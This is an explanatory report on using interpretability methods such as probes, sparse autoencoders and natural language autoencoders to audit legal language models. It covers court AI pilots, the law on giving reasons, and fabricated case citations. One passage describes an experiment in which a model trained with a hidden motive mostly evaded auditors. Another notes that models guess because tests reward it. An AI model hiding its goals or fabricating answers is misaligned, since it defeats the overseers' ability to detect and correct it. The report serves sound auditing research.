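# Using interpretability tools to audit language models in legal reasoning

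## Legal language models, features and audits

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Lawyers use such models to find authorities, draft documents, review contracts and summarise long files, and some judges use them to prepare rulings. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the numbers inside a model to work out how it produces its output. It becomes relevant to legal work when a person affected by something a model drafted asks why the model wrote what it did.

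### Who uses these models, and who answers for the result

In a survey released in November 2026, 28% of US firms with 20 or more lawyers said they had fully implemented generative AI across several practice areas, up from 11% a year earlier (Blake, 2026, *Full Generative AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms*). At firms with 150 or more lawyers, the share was 56%. Surveys by software vendors give higher figures, partly because they count any use, not just full rollout. Everlaw's *In-House Innovation Report* found that 86% of 300 US in-house legal professionals used generative AI, and LexisNexis' *Scaling up* found that 94% of 543 UK legal professionals did.

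Courts are starting to use language models too. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) reported that Los Angeles and Riverside counties are testing a tool from Learned Hand that drafts orders and research memos. The tool combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Judges have used it mainly in civil cases, though documents that CalMatters obtained suggest possible use in criminal ones. The company's founder, Shlomo Klapper, says it reaches court systems in ten states, including the Michigan Supreme Court, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026). In England, the Ministry of Justice plans to give Crown Court judges AI assistants for legal research and analysing case material, Scottish Legal News reported in *England: Judges to test AI assistants*.

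A person is supposed to answer for the result in these settings. Los Angeles judges must review and edit a draft before they adopt it as a tentative ruling, according to *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*. *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology* (Pemberton, 2026), an account of a three-judge panel written for the vendor that hosted the panel, also places final accountability with people. *Summarize This?* (Salyzyn, 2026) notes that Canada's Judicial Council updated its guidelines on AI in courts in October 2026, a month after several Quebec courts issued their own.

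A rule about who signs a ruling does not address how the draft was written. Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles County District Attorney, told KFI AM 640 that he worried a machine-written tentative ruling could sway a judge who had not yet done the legal analysis. If he is right, the cause of an error in the draft still matters after a judge has read and approved the draft.

### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, a pump manufacturer claims before a tribunal that a rival stole its trade secret, a method for calibrating pumps. The file contains an engineer's statement that a competent person could work out the method by buying a pump and taking it apart. Nothing in the file shows that the rival did this. The tribunal uses a language model to prepare advice, and the model's draft recommends dismissing the claim because the rival reverse-engineered the pump.

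The draft presents a possibility as something that happened, and trade-secret law has long distinguished the two. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) uses a catalogue of 26 legal factors (recurring patterns of facts that favour one side) for trade-secret disputes. Factor F16 covers information that a person *could* learn by reverse engineering, and Factor F25 covers a defendant who actually learned it that way. Both help the defendant, but they require different proof because F16 concerns the product and F25 concerns the defendant's conduct.

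The manufacturer can find the mistake by comparing the draft with the file, but the cause is harder to find. The model's internal state may not have separated the two factors, or it may have separated them without this affecting the draft. Or the model may have responded to familiar wording or to the commercial setting, alternatives that Zhang and Ashley raise about reverse engineering in particular. Correcting the sentence in this draft would not remove any of these causes, so the model could make the same mistake with the next claimant.

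### Activations and probes

A model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes in information from other tokens as a weighted sum, and a small network called an MLP transforms the result. The layer adds its output to each token's running list, called the residual stream, and passes the list on. The numbers a model computes while processing a text are its activations.

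Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, has 36 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers per token in the residual stream at each layer (Qwen Team, 2026, *Qwen-Scope*). A witness statement of a thousand tokens therefore produces about 147 million numbers in the residual stream alone. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a model from such inner workings. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from local explainability, which starts from a model's outputs on particular tasks.

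The simplest instrument is the linear probe, a small classifier that reads one property from the activations. To build one for F25, a researcher collects passages in which a defendant did reverse-engineer something and passages in which no defendant did, records the model's activations $x$ on each, and fits a weighted sum

$$s = w \cdot x + b$$

so that $s$ is high for the first group and low for the second. The model itself does not change. If the probe also works on passages held back from the fitting, the property is decodable, meaning that a classifier can read it from the activations. Zhang and Ashley report as much for all 26 factors in three open models. A decodable property may still play no part in what the model writes, in the way that an accountant's records may contain a figure that never entered the tax return.

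### Sparse autoencoders

Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can be used to search for properties that nobody has named in advance. They address the problem that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) attributes this to superposition, in which a model seems to represent more properties than it has neurons by encoding each property as a combination of neurons.

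An SAE is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few items from a very long list. In its standard form it has an encoder, a decoder and a loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The encoder turns the activation $x$ into a longer list $f$, using the function ReLU to replace every negative entry with zero. The decoder then produces an approximation of $x$ from $f$. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a feature, a direction in the model's activations that tends to correspond to one recognisable kind of content, and the matching entry of $f$ gives its strength. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, which is a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the strengths.

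Take an activation of three numbers, $x = (3, 4, 1)$, with all biases zero, and four features:

- A = (1, 0, 0)
- B = (0, 1, 0)
- C = (0, 0, 1)
- D = (0.6, 0.8, 0)

Suppose the encoder's sums for A, B, C and D are −1, −2, 1 and 5. ReLU leaves $f = (0, 0, 1, 5)$. The decoder adds one unit of C to five units of D and gets (0, 0, 1) + (3, 4, 0) = (3, 4, 1), which is the original activation. A, B and C with strengths 3, 4 and 1 would rebuild it equally well, but with a penalty of $8\lambda$ instead of $6\lambda$, so the loss is lower for the code with two active features.

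The penalty can also remove information. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the code with C and D has a loss of 0.6. At $\lambda = 2$ its loss is 12, while a code that drops C has a squared error of 1 plus a penalty of 10, a total of 11, so minimizing the loss now favors an incomplete description of the activation. If C had represented the difference between "could have" and "did", an auditor would not find that difference in the list of active features.

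Later designs change how the network enforces sparsity. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, kept only the $k$ strongest features for each activation and dropped the penalty, which had also pushed all strengths towards zero. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, gave each feature its own learned threshold and penalised the number of active features instead of their total strength. Even large SAEs can lose information. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced those activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4's prediction error rose to the level expected of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

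Features don't come with labels, so researchers usually collect the texts on which a feature is most active and ask a person or another language model to summarise what they share. The resulting label can be misleading. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet a description that covered every use of "stop" scored well in an automated test. "Reverse engineering" might be a similarly loose label for a feature that responds to both F16 and F25. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) therefore treat every label as a hypothesis to be tested on near misses as well as clear examples. A readout is a classifier that predicts a legal factor from one or a few selected features rather than from the whole activation.

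### Ablation, steering and circuits

To learn whether a feature affects the output, researchers change it and run the model again. Ablation removes a component or sets it to zero. In the toy case, ablating D means subtracting five units of D from the activation, which leaves (0, 0, 1). Subtracting from the original activation is safer than inserting an edited reconstruction. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain that the insertion also deletes whatever the SAE failed to capture, and that loss alone might change the output.

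Steering strengthens or weakens a direction $d$ by a chosen amount $\alpha$:

$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

The Qwen Team describe a model that began to mix Chinese into its reply to an English prompt. The researchers ranked the features active on that reply, found a strong one associated with Chinese text, and suppressed it. The reply then stayed in English. This result was easy to check because readers can see which language a text is in. In a legal draft, it would be harder to tell whether suppressing a "reverse engineering" feature had removed the false finding or merely made the model worse at discussing pumps.

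A circuit is a set of connected components said to carry out a particular behaviour. In the pump case, it might run from features for dismantling a product, through a feature for lawful acquisition, to the words recommending dismissal. Researchers look for circuits with transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but approximate the computation of an MLP instead of reconstructing an activation. McDougall and colleagues note that the direct links between transcoder features become simple multiplications once the researcher holds attention fixed. This makes it easier to trace how much each feature contributed to the next. The resulting diagram is a hypothesis until someone has tested its links.

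A feature-level explanation accounts for an output in terms of the features that were active and affected it. It is faithful to the degree that it describes what actually produced the output. Such explanations become mechanistic evidence when someone uses them to support a claim about a model's behaviour. Lamsiyah and colleagues insist on separating faithfulness from usefulness, because a feature may predict or steer a property well without being part of the process by which the unaltered model reached its answer.

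### The tools available in 2026

Training SAEs is expensive, so most outside researchers rely on published collections. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and its makers list auditing among the intended uses. Qwen-Scope covers seven Qwen models, but six are base models, which have learned only to continue text. A legal assistant normally runs on a version trained further to follow instructions. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) supplies SAEs for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. The collections that paper compares are all for Llama, Gemma or Qwen models with downloadable weights, so an auditor could not simply apply them to the mix of commercial models in a tool like Learned Hand's.

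*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which replaces the list of features with sentences. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short English description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The NLAs in the study recovered 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't require the descriptions to be true. They usually got the general theme right, but some contained details that were absent from the text, such as the name of a king when the passage mentioned only a dynasty. Such errors are a problem in law, where F16 and F25 share a theme and differ in the specifics.

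Activation oracles, a related tool, are fine-tuned copies of the model that take activations and a question about them as input. They are trained on questions whose answers are already known (*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims in NLA descriptions and extended the method to several layers at once, but found that long training could make NLAs worse at some auditing tasks. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that even an accurate description of an activation would not by itself show why the answer followed from it.

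### Output-only and white-box audits

An audit is an organised examination of a system against a stated standard, ending in a finding that others can check. AI developers often use the word more narrowly. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), for example, uses "auditing" to mean investigating whether a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers did not intend. A legal audit would usually apply a different standard, such as requiring advice to a tribunal to rest on facts in the file.

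In an output-only audit, the auditor supplies inputs and examines the outputs. For the pump case, the auditor could prepare many versions of the file, some in which the rival took a pump apart and others in which it merely could have, and count how often the draft states the wrong one. This test can show that the error is systematic, and any customer with access to the tool can run it. A white-box audit also requires permission and the means to inspect the model's weights and activations. The auditor could then check whether a feature for actual reverse engineering was active on the engineer's statement, suppress it, and see whether the recommendation changed. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) follows this order, starting with a disparity in outputs, linking it to features, and then testing the link by intervention.

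Experiments can partly show how much looking inside a model adds to an audit. Anthropic gave an automated auditor a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive, which explained dozens of odd habits such as putting chocolate in every recipe. With NLAs, and without access to the training data, the auditor identified the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts. Without NLAs it succeeded in under 3%, even when it had other interpretability tools. NLAs therefore raised the success rate severalfold, but the auditor still failed in most attempts, even though researchers had planted a single answer for it to find, which nobody has done in the pump case.

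### The argument for feature-level accountability

The hope that audits of this kind could serve the law depends on several claims, which different people defend in different literatures. The argument below is a reconstruction that puts these claims in order, and no single author has to accept all of it. Each premise needs separate evidence because it could be false even if the ones before it are true. For example, a model might contain a feature that matches F25 exactly but never use it, and every researcher might accept a finding about a model whose owner will not open it to a court.

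1. Some legal duties require knowing what caused an output.
2. Methods that leave the model closed cannot fully show this.
3. Models contain features that match legal concepts.
4. Investigators can show that those features drive outputs.
5. Independent auditors would agree on the finding.
6. Courts and regulators could obtain the finding and accept it.

Therefore, feature-level explanations can support the accountability that the law demands.

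## What the law asks of an explanation

The argument's first premise is that some legal duties require knowing what caused an output. Whether this is true depends partly on what "explanation" means, and lawyers and engineers use the word for at least four different things.

### Four things called explanation

A justification gives reasons why a decision is legally right, regardless of what caused the decision. In the pump case, the model's draft already contains a justification. It says the claim fails because the law allows reverse engineering and the rival reverse-engineered the pump. This is a bad justification because nothing in the file supports the statement that the rival reverse-engineered the pump, and the manufacturer can point that out without knowing anything about the model.

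A causal account describes what produced the decision. In the case of the draft, the model may have failed to separate "could have" from "did", or it may tend to treat any mention of dismantling a product as lawful copying. A tribunal would not give either as a reason for dismissing a claim.

A record of process shows who did what, and in what order. Here it would include the model's version, the tribunal's instructions, the documents it supplied, the model's draft and the edits someone made before signing. Such a record might show that nobody opened the engineer's statement after the draft arrived, but it would not explain why the model got the statement wrong. Another weakness, noted in *A relationship and not a thing* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2022), is that developers usually document their own systems, so they choose which features and consequences to record.

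Contestation information is whatever lets an affected person test and challenge the decision. The manufacturer might need only the file, the draft and a chance to respond before the tribunal rules. A party who suspected that the tool favoured defendants would need more, such as the tool's results in other cases or permission to run altered files through it.

*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) describes INACIA, a Brazilian tool in which a language model sorts cases by their legal merit and then writes out reasons for the category it chose. Those reasons justify the category, but they may not accurately describe how the model chose it. A litigant who assumes they do could use an appeal to challenge a factor that had almost no effect on the sorting.

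### The duty to give reasons

Judges mainly owe the parties a justification for their decisions. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair trial, and Metikoš and van Domselaar identify two duties within it that bear on AI in courts. Judges must give reasons for their verdicts and disclose relevant documents that the court holds. In H. v. Belgium (1987), one of the cases they cite, a bar council refused a disbarred lawyer's requests for readmission with almost no explanation. The European Court of Human Rights found that this violated Article 6.

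In Van de Hurk v. the Netherlands (1994), the Strasbourg court held that this duty does not require judges to answer every argument in detail. But they cannot ignore an argument that might decide the case. Spain lost Ruiz Torija v. Spain (1994) because an appeal court had said nothing about a tenant's argument that his landlord had sued too late. If the pump tribunal sat in a country that has joined the Convention, and the manufacturer had argued that its rival never took a pump apart, a ruling that ignored the point would probably breach Article 6. If the tribunal addressed the point but got it wrong, the manufacturer would usually have to bring an ordinary appeal.

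American practice varies more. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) reports that a judge can rule on a request for a hearing with little or no explanation but must explain a criminal sentence, so that the defendant can detect and challenge an error. No one can compel a jury to explain its verdict. One justification is that public accountability might push jurors towards verdicts that are popular but legally wrong.

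The duty to disclose documents could matter more for AI than the duty to give reasons. The parties should see a model's draft if it is a relevant document held by the court, but they probably won't if it is more like a law clerk's private memo. As of December 2025, Metikoš and van Domselaar knew of no case law on what Article 6 requires when judges use AI. Neither the duty to disclose nor the duty to give reasons requires a judge to describe how the conclusion first came to mind.

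### Looking behind the stated reasons

American courts usually forbid questioning officials about how they reached a decision. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Morgan* (1941), about the rates that the Secretary of Agriculture set for market agencies at stockyards. The agencies' lawyers had questioned the Secretary under oath about how he studied the record and whom he consulted. The Court held that he should not have been questioned about this, just as a judge could not be. In 1936, in the same litigation, it had ruled that the official who decides must personally consider the evidence. The people this duty protects therefore usually cannot question the official to find out whether he performed it.

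This is a serious objection to premise 1. If a court will not ask what led a human official to a decision, it is hard to see why it should ask what led a machine to a draft. A higher court can check whether the written reasons hold up against the record.

Some legal inquiries, however, depend on the real cause of a decision. American trial lawyers can normally strike some prospective jurors without saying why. But under Batson v. Kentucky (1986), if a defendant points to facts suggesting that the prosecutor struck jurors because of their race, the prosecutor must give a race-neutral reason, and the judge must decide whether it is the real one. Even a sensible reason fails if it is false. Defence lawyers often test the reason by checking whether the prosecutor kept white jurors to whom it also applied. In Foster v. Chatman (2016), the defence had stronger evidence in the prosecution's own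 notes, which had the Black jurors' names highlighted, and the Supreme Court ruled for the defendant.

In Department of Commerce v. New York (2019), the Supreme Court reviewed the Secretary of Commerce's decision to add a citizenship question to the census. He said that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Documents showed that he had wanted the question since early in his tenure, and that his staff had looked for an agency to request it. The Court found the stated reason contrived and sent the matter back. It also accepted that officials may have unstated motives alongside a genuine reason, and that challengers must make a strong showing of bad faith before a court looks further into their motives. The Secretary never testified because the Court had blocked his deposition, so the challengers relied on documents and on other officials.

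Juries get still more protection. In Tanner v. United States (1987), the Court refused to let jurors testify that other jurors had been drinking and taking drugs during the trial. It made an exception in Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado (2017), after two jurors reported that a third had argued for conviction because the defendant was Mexican. A court may now hear such testimony if a juror clearly stated that they relied on racial stereotypes or animus to convict.

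The litigants in these cases had to present more than suspicion before a court would examine a decision-maker's thinking: a pattern of jury strikes, documents that contradicted an official, or a juror's own words. A claimant who wanted to inspect a model's activations could expect to face a similar threshold.

Part of the rationale for the rule weakens when a machine wrote the text, because AI systems do not feel the social pressure that jury secrecy guards against, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe. But courts would still want cases to end, and asking how much a draft influenced a ruling would still mean asking about the judge's thinking, which the Morgan rule protects.

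### A judge who tosses a coin

Suppose the evidence in the pump case is so evenly balanced that a careful judge could decide either way. The judge tosses a coin and dismisses the claim because it lands heads. She then writes a flawless opinion in which every finding rests on the file, every authority is real and she answers every argument.

As far as any reader could tell, she has met the duty to give reasons. The result is legally defensible, an appeal court would find no ground in the opinion for reversing it, and the manufacturer can test each step of the argument. But she has breached the duty to decide by weighing the evidence, and she has misled the parties about how she decided. This can end a judge's career. In 2007 the Supreme Court of Virginia removed a judge, James Michael Shull, for conduct that included tossing a coin to settle a visitation dispute.

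How much it matters morally that a judge decided a case by coin toss depends on the purpose of legal procedure. Metikoš and van Domselaar contrast Ronald Dworkin's view, that litigants have a moral right to a correct decision and procedure matters as a means to it, with theories on which a bad process can wrong someone even when the result is right. On Dworkin's view, a claimant who deserved to lose and lost on a coin toss has little to complain about. Judicial discipline reflects the opposite intuition, that the coin toss still wrongs the claimant.

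A judge who signs a model's draft without considering the file breaches the same duty as one who decides by tossing a coin, even if the draft is correct. Relying on the model may also add unequal treatment to that breach. A fair coin gives both sides the same chance, but a model that responds to the commercial setting or to familiar wording may favour the same side in every similar case. Nobody could detect this bias from one flawless opinion. They would have to examine many rulings or the model itself.

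### What Loomis and the Houston teachers obtained

Two American cases about secret scoring tools show how much access litigants have managed to get in practice. Neither involved a language model.

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His presentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. He scored as high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge cited the assessment when he ruled out probation. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, treated the weighting of the factors as a trade secret, so Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of information the court used to sentence him.

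In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis, who got neither the scoring algorithm nor a new sentence. The justices reasoned that he could review the 21 questions and answers in the report, such as how often the police had arrested him, and could dispute the resulting scores. But they barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give independent reasons for a sentence. They also required future reports to warn that the weighting is secret and that Wisconsin had not completed a validation study, which tests how often a system is right on cases like those in which it will be used.

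The case raised two causal questions. The first was whether COMPAS treats being male as a risk factor or merely compares men with other men. The parties disagreed, and nobody outside the company could say who was right because the method was secret. The court upheld the use of gender as a way to make the scores more accurate, and added that Loomis had not proved that the sentencing judge relied on gender. The second question was whether the scores had affected the sentence at all. The court accepted the judge's own later statement that the sentence would have been exactly the same without them. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that people are notoriously inaccurate when they explain their decisions afterwards, so the statement was weak evidence that the scores had no effect.

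The Houston teachers did better in court. Their school district rated them partly with EVAAS, a statistical model that compares pupils' progress in test scores with a statewide average. The district aimed to remove most of the teachers with low ratings. SAS, which owned the model, did not show the code to the teachers or the district. The district admitted that it never checked the scores and that teachers could not reproduce them. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, despite having far more access than any teacher. Correcting one teacher's score could change everyone else's, so a teacher would have needed the data behind all the scores to verify her own.

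In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas let teachers proceed with their claim that scoring them with a secret algorithm denied them a fair procedure. He relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests after a laboratory had destroyed the samples. In both cases, a general description of the method was not enough. He did not order SAS, the algorithm's owner, to reveal anything. He wrote that the remedy for an unconstitutional policy built on a secret algorithm was to overturn the policy and keep the algorithm secret. He rejected the teachers' other claims, including that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational way of judging teachers.

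The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not independently test or challenge, according to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*. It also paid $237,000 towards the union's legal fees, as reported in American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017).

The cases came out differently mainly because of how much weight each court thought the score had carried. In Wisconsin, the justices concluded that the judge had given it little or no weight. In Houston, the district's policy made low scores a ground for losing a job.

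The Houston reasoning would only partly help someone challenging a language model. The judge used "accuracy" to mean that SAS had calculated a score correctly, by its own method and from the right data. A language model can run exactly as its developer intended and still confuse what a rival could have done with what the rival did. Running it again might reproduce the mistake.

### Stewart's count of 168 cases

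A wider survey suggests that being able to check a decision matters more than receiving an explanation of it. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) collected 168 challenges to algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, using legal databases, regulators' enforcement actions, journalism and advocacy groups' case lists. They cover hiring, credit, housing, healthcare, policing, welfare and online platforms. Stewart coded whether the challengers had full, partial or no access to evidence about the system. Those with partial access had the system's outputs, or could infer patterns from aggregate data, but could not see its inputs or logic. A challenge counted as successful if it led to a favourable judgment, an injunction, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

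In the cases that had ended, 101 of the 109 challengers with some access to evidence succeeded, compared with 1 of the 11 without. Among challengers with access, the quality of the explanation made almost no difference. The success rate was 94% both for those who received a detailed explanation and for those who received none. All four challengers who received a detailed explanation but no access to evidence lost.

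Stewart sorts failed challenges into five types:

- **Opacity:** the person never learns why the decision went against them.
- **Explanation without evidence:** they receive reasons but cannot verify them.
- **Evidence without a forum:** they have proof and nowhere to take it.
- **A forum without standards:** reviewers can decide however they like.
- **Standards without remedies:** the challenge succeeds and nobody corrects the decision.

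Stewart thinks most work on explainable AI addresses only opacity. A feature-level explanation could have the same limitation. If the vendor told the pump manufacturer that a "reverse engineering" feature had been active, and no independent person could check this, the manufacturer would have an explanation without evidence.

Stewart says the gap almost certainly reflects selection, because lawyers avoid cases they cannot prove and strong cases may win access because they are strong. The coding, done by one person, also has problems. Stewart lists Loomis as having no access, although he had his scores and the answers behind them, which seems to fit the definition of partial access. Three failed cases, against Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn, count as access cases in the main text and as no-access cases in the appendix. Several of the no-access failures may have had little to do with evidence,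 since three involved arbitration and two were complaints on which the Federal Trade Commission took no action. Also missing is the Houston case, in which the surviving claim was based on the teachers' inability to check their scores.

The 9% success rate is an unreliable estimate because there were so few no-access cases. The finding about explanations is more plausible, since it fits what happened in Houston, but four cases are too few to establish it.

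As a remedy, Stewart proposes a right to make up to 50 queries with altered inputs and see whether the result changes, without disclosure of the system's internals. The pump manufacturer could delete the engineer's statement and see whether the draft still recommended dismissal. That would provide causal evidence without anyone inspecting the model.

### Disputes in which the cause matters

Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose three conditions under which society expects a decision-maker to explain a decision. The decision must have affected someone else, there must be some value in knowing whether it was wrong, and there must be some reason to suspect an error. The pump draft would meet all three if the tribunal adopted it. But the conditions cover explanations of any kind, and many disputes never call for a causal one.

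| Dispute | What the complainant has to show | Whether the cause matters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary appeal | The reasons misstate the law or lack support in the file | No |
| Intentional discrimination | A forbidden ground, such as race, affected the decision | Yes |
| Pretext | The official's stated reason was not the real one | Yes, after a strong showing of bad faith |
| Failure to decide | The judge adopted a draft without considering the case | Yes, but the relevant cause is the judge's conduct |
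| Misuse of a tool | A score or draft carried more weight than the law allows | Yes, though a court may take the judge's word |
| Claim against a vendor | A defect in the tool caused a loss | Yes |
| Request to stop using a tool | The error is likely to recur | Sometimes, since repeated tests may be enough |

Complainants do not always have to prove the cause at the outset. Doshi-Velez and colleagues explain that in jury selection, employment and housing, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes people of one race or gender can be enough to make the decision-maker explain it. The legal question about cause is also usually simple, such as whether race changed the outcome. Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that an investigator can often answer it by varying the input, much as a court can assess a person's decision without tracing signals through neurons. Premise 1 is therefore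 true of some disputes, but those disputes do not necessarily require evidence from inside a model.

The pump manufacturer's case belongs in the table's first row. The manufacturer can win an ordinary appeal by showing that nothing in the file indicates its rival had a dismantled pump. It would need a causal account if it sued the vendor for its losses or alleged that the tribunal had never considered the file. It might also need one to show that the tool systematically favours defendants, though a single mistaken sentence would be weak grounds for suspecting that.

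## How language models fail on legal tasks

The model in the pump case presented a possibility as a fact, but it could have failed in other ways. Each kind of failure leaves different traces, so an auditor has to know which kind to look for.

| Failure | Example in the pump case |
|---|---|
| Invented authority | The draft cites a trade-secret decision that no court ever gave |
| Unsupported claim | The draft cites a real decision, or a real document in the file, for something it does not contain |
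| Misread law | The draft misapplies a statute or follows a precedent that a later court overruled |
| Unstable answer | The model recommends dismissal, then the opposite when a clerk repeats or rewords the question |
| Undue sway | The model favours whichever side has the more skilful lawyer |
| Unequal treatment | The model rejects a small firm's claim but would accept a famous company's on the same facts |

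The mistake in the draft is an unsupported claim. The engineer's statement is real, but the engineer does not say in it that the rival took a pump apart. A careful reader can find an invented authority, an unsupported claim or a misread statute in a single draft, but must compare several drafts to find instability, undue sway or unequal treatment.

### Invented authorities

The best-known invented authorities appeared in Mata v. Avianca, a personal injury claim against an airline. Two lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the airline objected, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public database. Writers usually call such inventions hallucinations, though many use the word for any false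 statement by a model.

One explanation for these failures is that developers reward guessing. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) summarises the argument: if a test gives points for right answers and none for admitting ignorance, a model that always guesses will outscore one that sometimes declines to answer.

Early models often made up answers to legal questions. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl et al., 2024) tested them with questions such as which precedent an opinion cited and in what year a court overruled a case. The models hallucinated between 58% and 88% of the time, according to the summary in *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026).

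In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) measured how the rate of false legal citations changed over time. They gave eight ChatGPT models, released between late 2023 and late 2025, the same 92 requests for legal documents, then looked up more than 8,000 citations in two databases of US law. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or the reference led to a case with a different name. About 25% of the GPT-3.5 models' citations were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for versions of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

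Small rates add up over a long document. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would contain at least one false one with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.0123)^{20} \approx 22\%$$

at GPT-4o's rate, and about 74% at GPT-5.1's. Newer models also cite more cases per document, so the number of false citations can grow even when the rate does not.

All eight models were defaults for free ChatGPT users, so *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a blog post about the study, limits its conclusion to free and low-cost models. The results do not give a rate for the strongest models of 2026 or for a research tool that looks up each case before citing it.

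### Why a count of incidents is not an error rate

Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started his database of hallucinations in legal filings in April 2025 because he found little data on how common they were. By 23 November 2026 it listed 2,334 cases, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The number of new cases he logged has fallen this year, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He mostly credits better models and tools, and he doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem. A separate UK tracker had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October, according to Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*.

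A case normally enters Charlotin's database only if a court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on invented material. The count therefore depends on several things besides how often models err:

$$C = N \times u \times e \times d$$

Here $C$ is the number of recorded cases, $N$ is the number of all court cases, $u$ is the share in which someone used AI, $e$ is the error rate, or the share of those that contain invented material, and $d$ is the share of cases with invented material that a court notices and writes about. The database supplies only $C$.

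*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software vendor Clio, divides an earlier count of 955 US incidents by the roughly 40 million US cases filed since January 2023 and gets about 0.002%, or one incident per 41,000 cases. Clio warns that the true figure is almost certainly higher because some errors go unnoticed. The 40 million cases also include those in which nobody used AI. If people used AI in a tenth of the cases and courts caught a tenth of the errors, the error rate $e$ among cases involving AI would be about 0.24%. If courts caught only one error in a hundred, it would be 2.4%. These proportions are invented, but they show that the same count is compatible with very different error rates.

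The recent decline is hard to interpret for the same reason. Models may be inventing fewer cases, as Charlotin believes, but lawyers may also be checking more citations before they file, or courts may be missing errors that have become harder to spot. The data for the latest quarter are also incomplete.

The people in the database are not typical users either. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*), who lack access to commercial legal databases, according to Liu and colleagues. Some lawyers, who have less excuse, also cite nonexistent cases. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned one who had promised not to repeat a made-up citation and then cited more nonexistent cases in the next sentence (Scientific American, *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*). The database also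 cannot show which models are worst, because most incidents up to December 2025 did not identify the model (Social Science Space, 2026, *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents*).

Judges have made such errors too. In June 2025 a Georgia appeals court threw out a judge's order favoring a party who seemed to have relied on AI-invented cases. Belanger (2025), in *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, described it as apparently the first known ruling of its kind. Demir notes that Charlotin's database now includes judges' own orders. The Georgia order shows that a false citation can survive a judge's review, the safeguard that courts testing AI drafts rely on.

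### Real sources that do not support the claim

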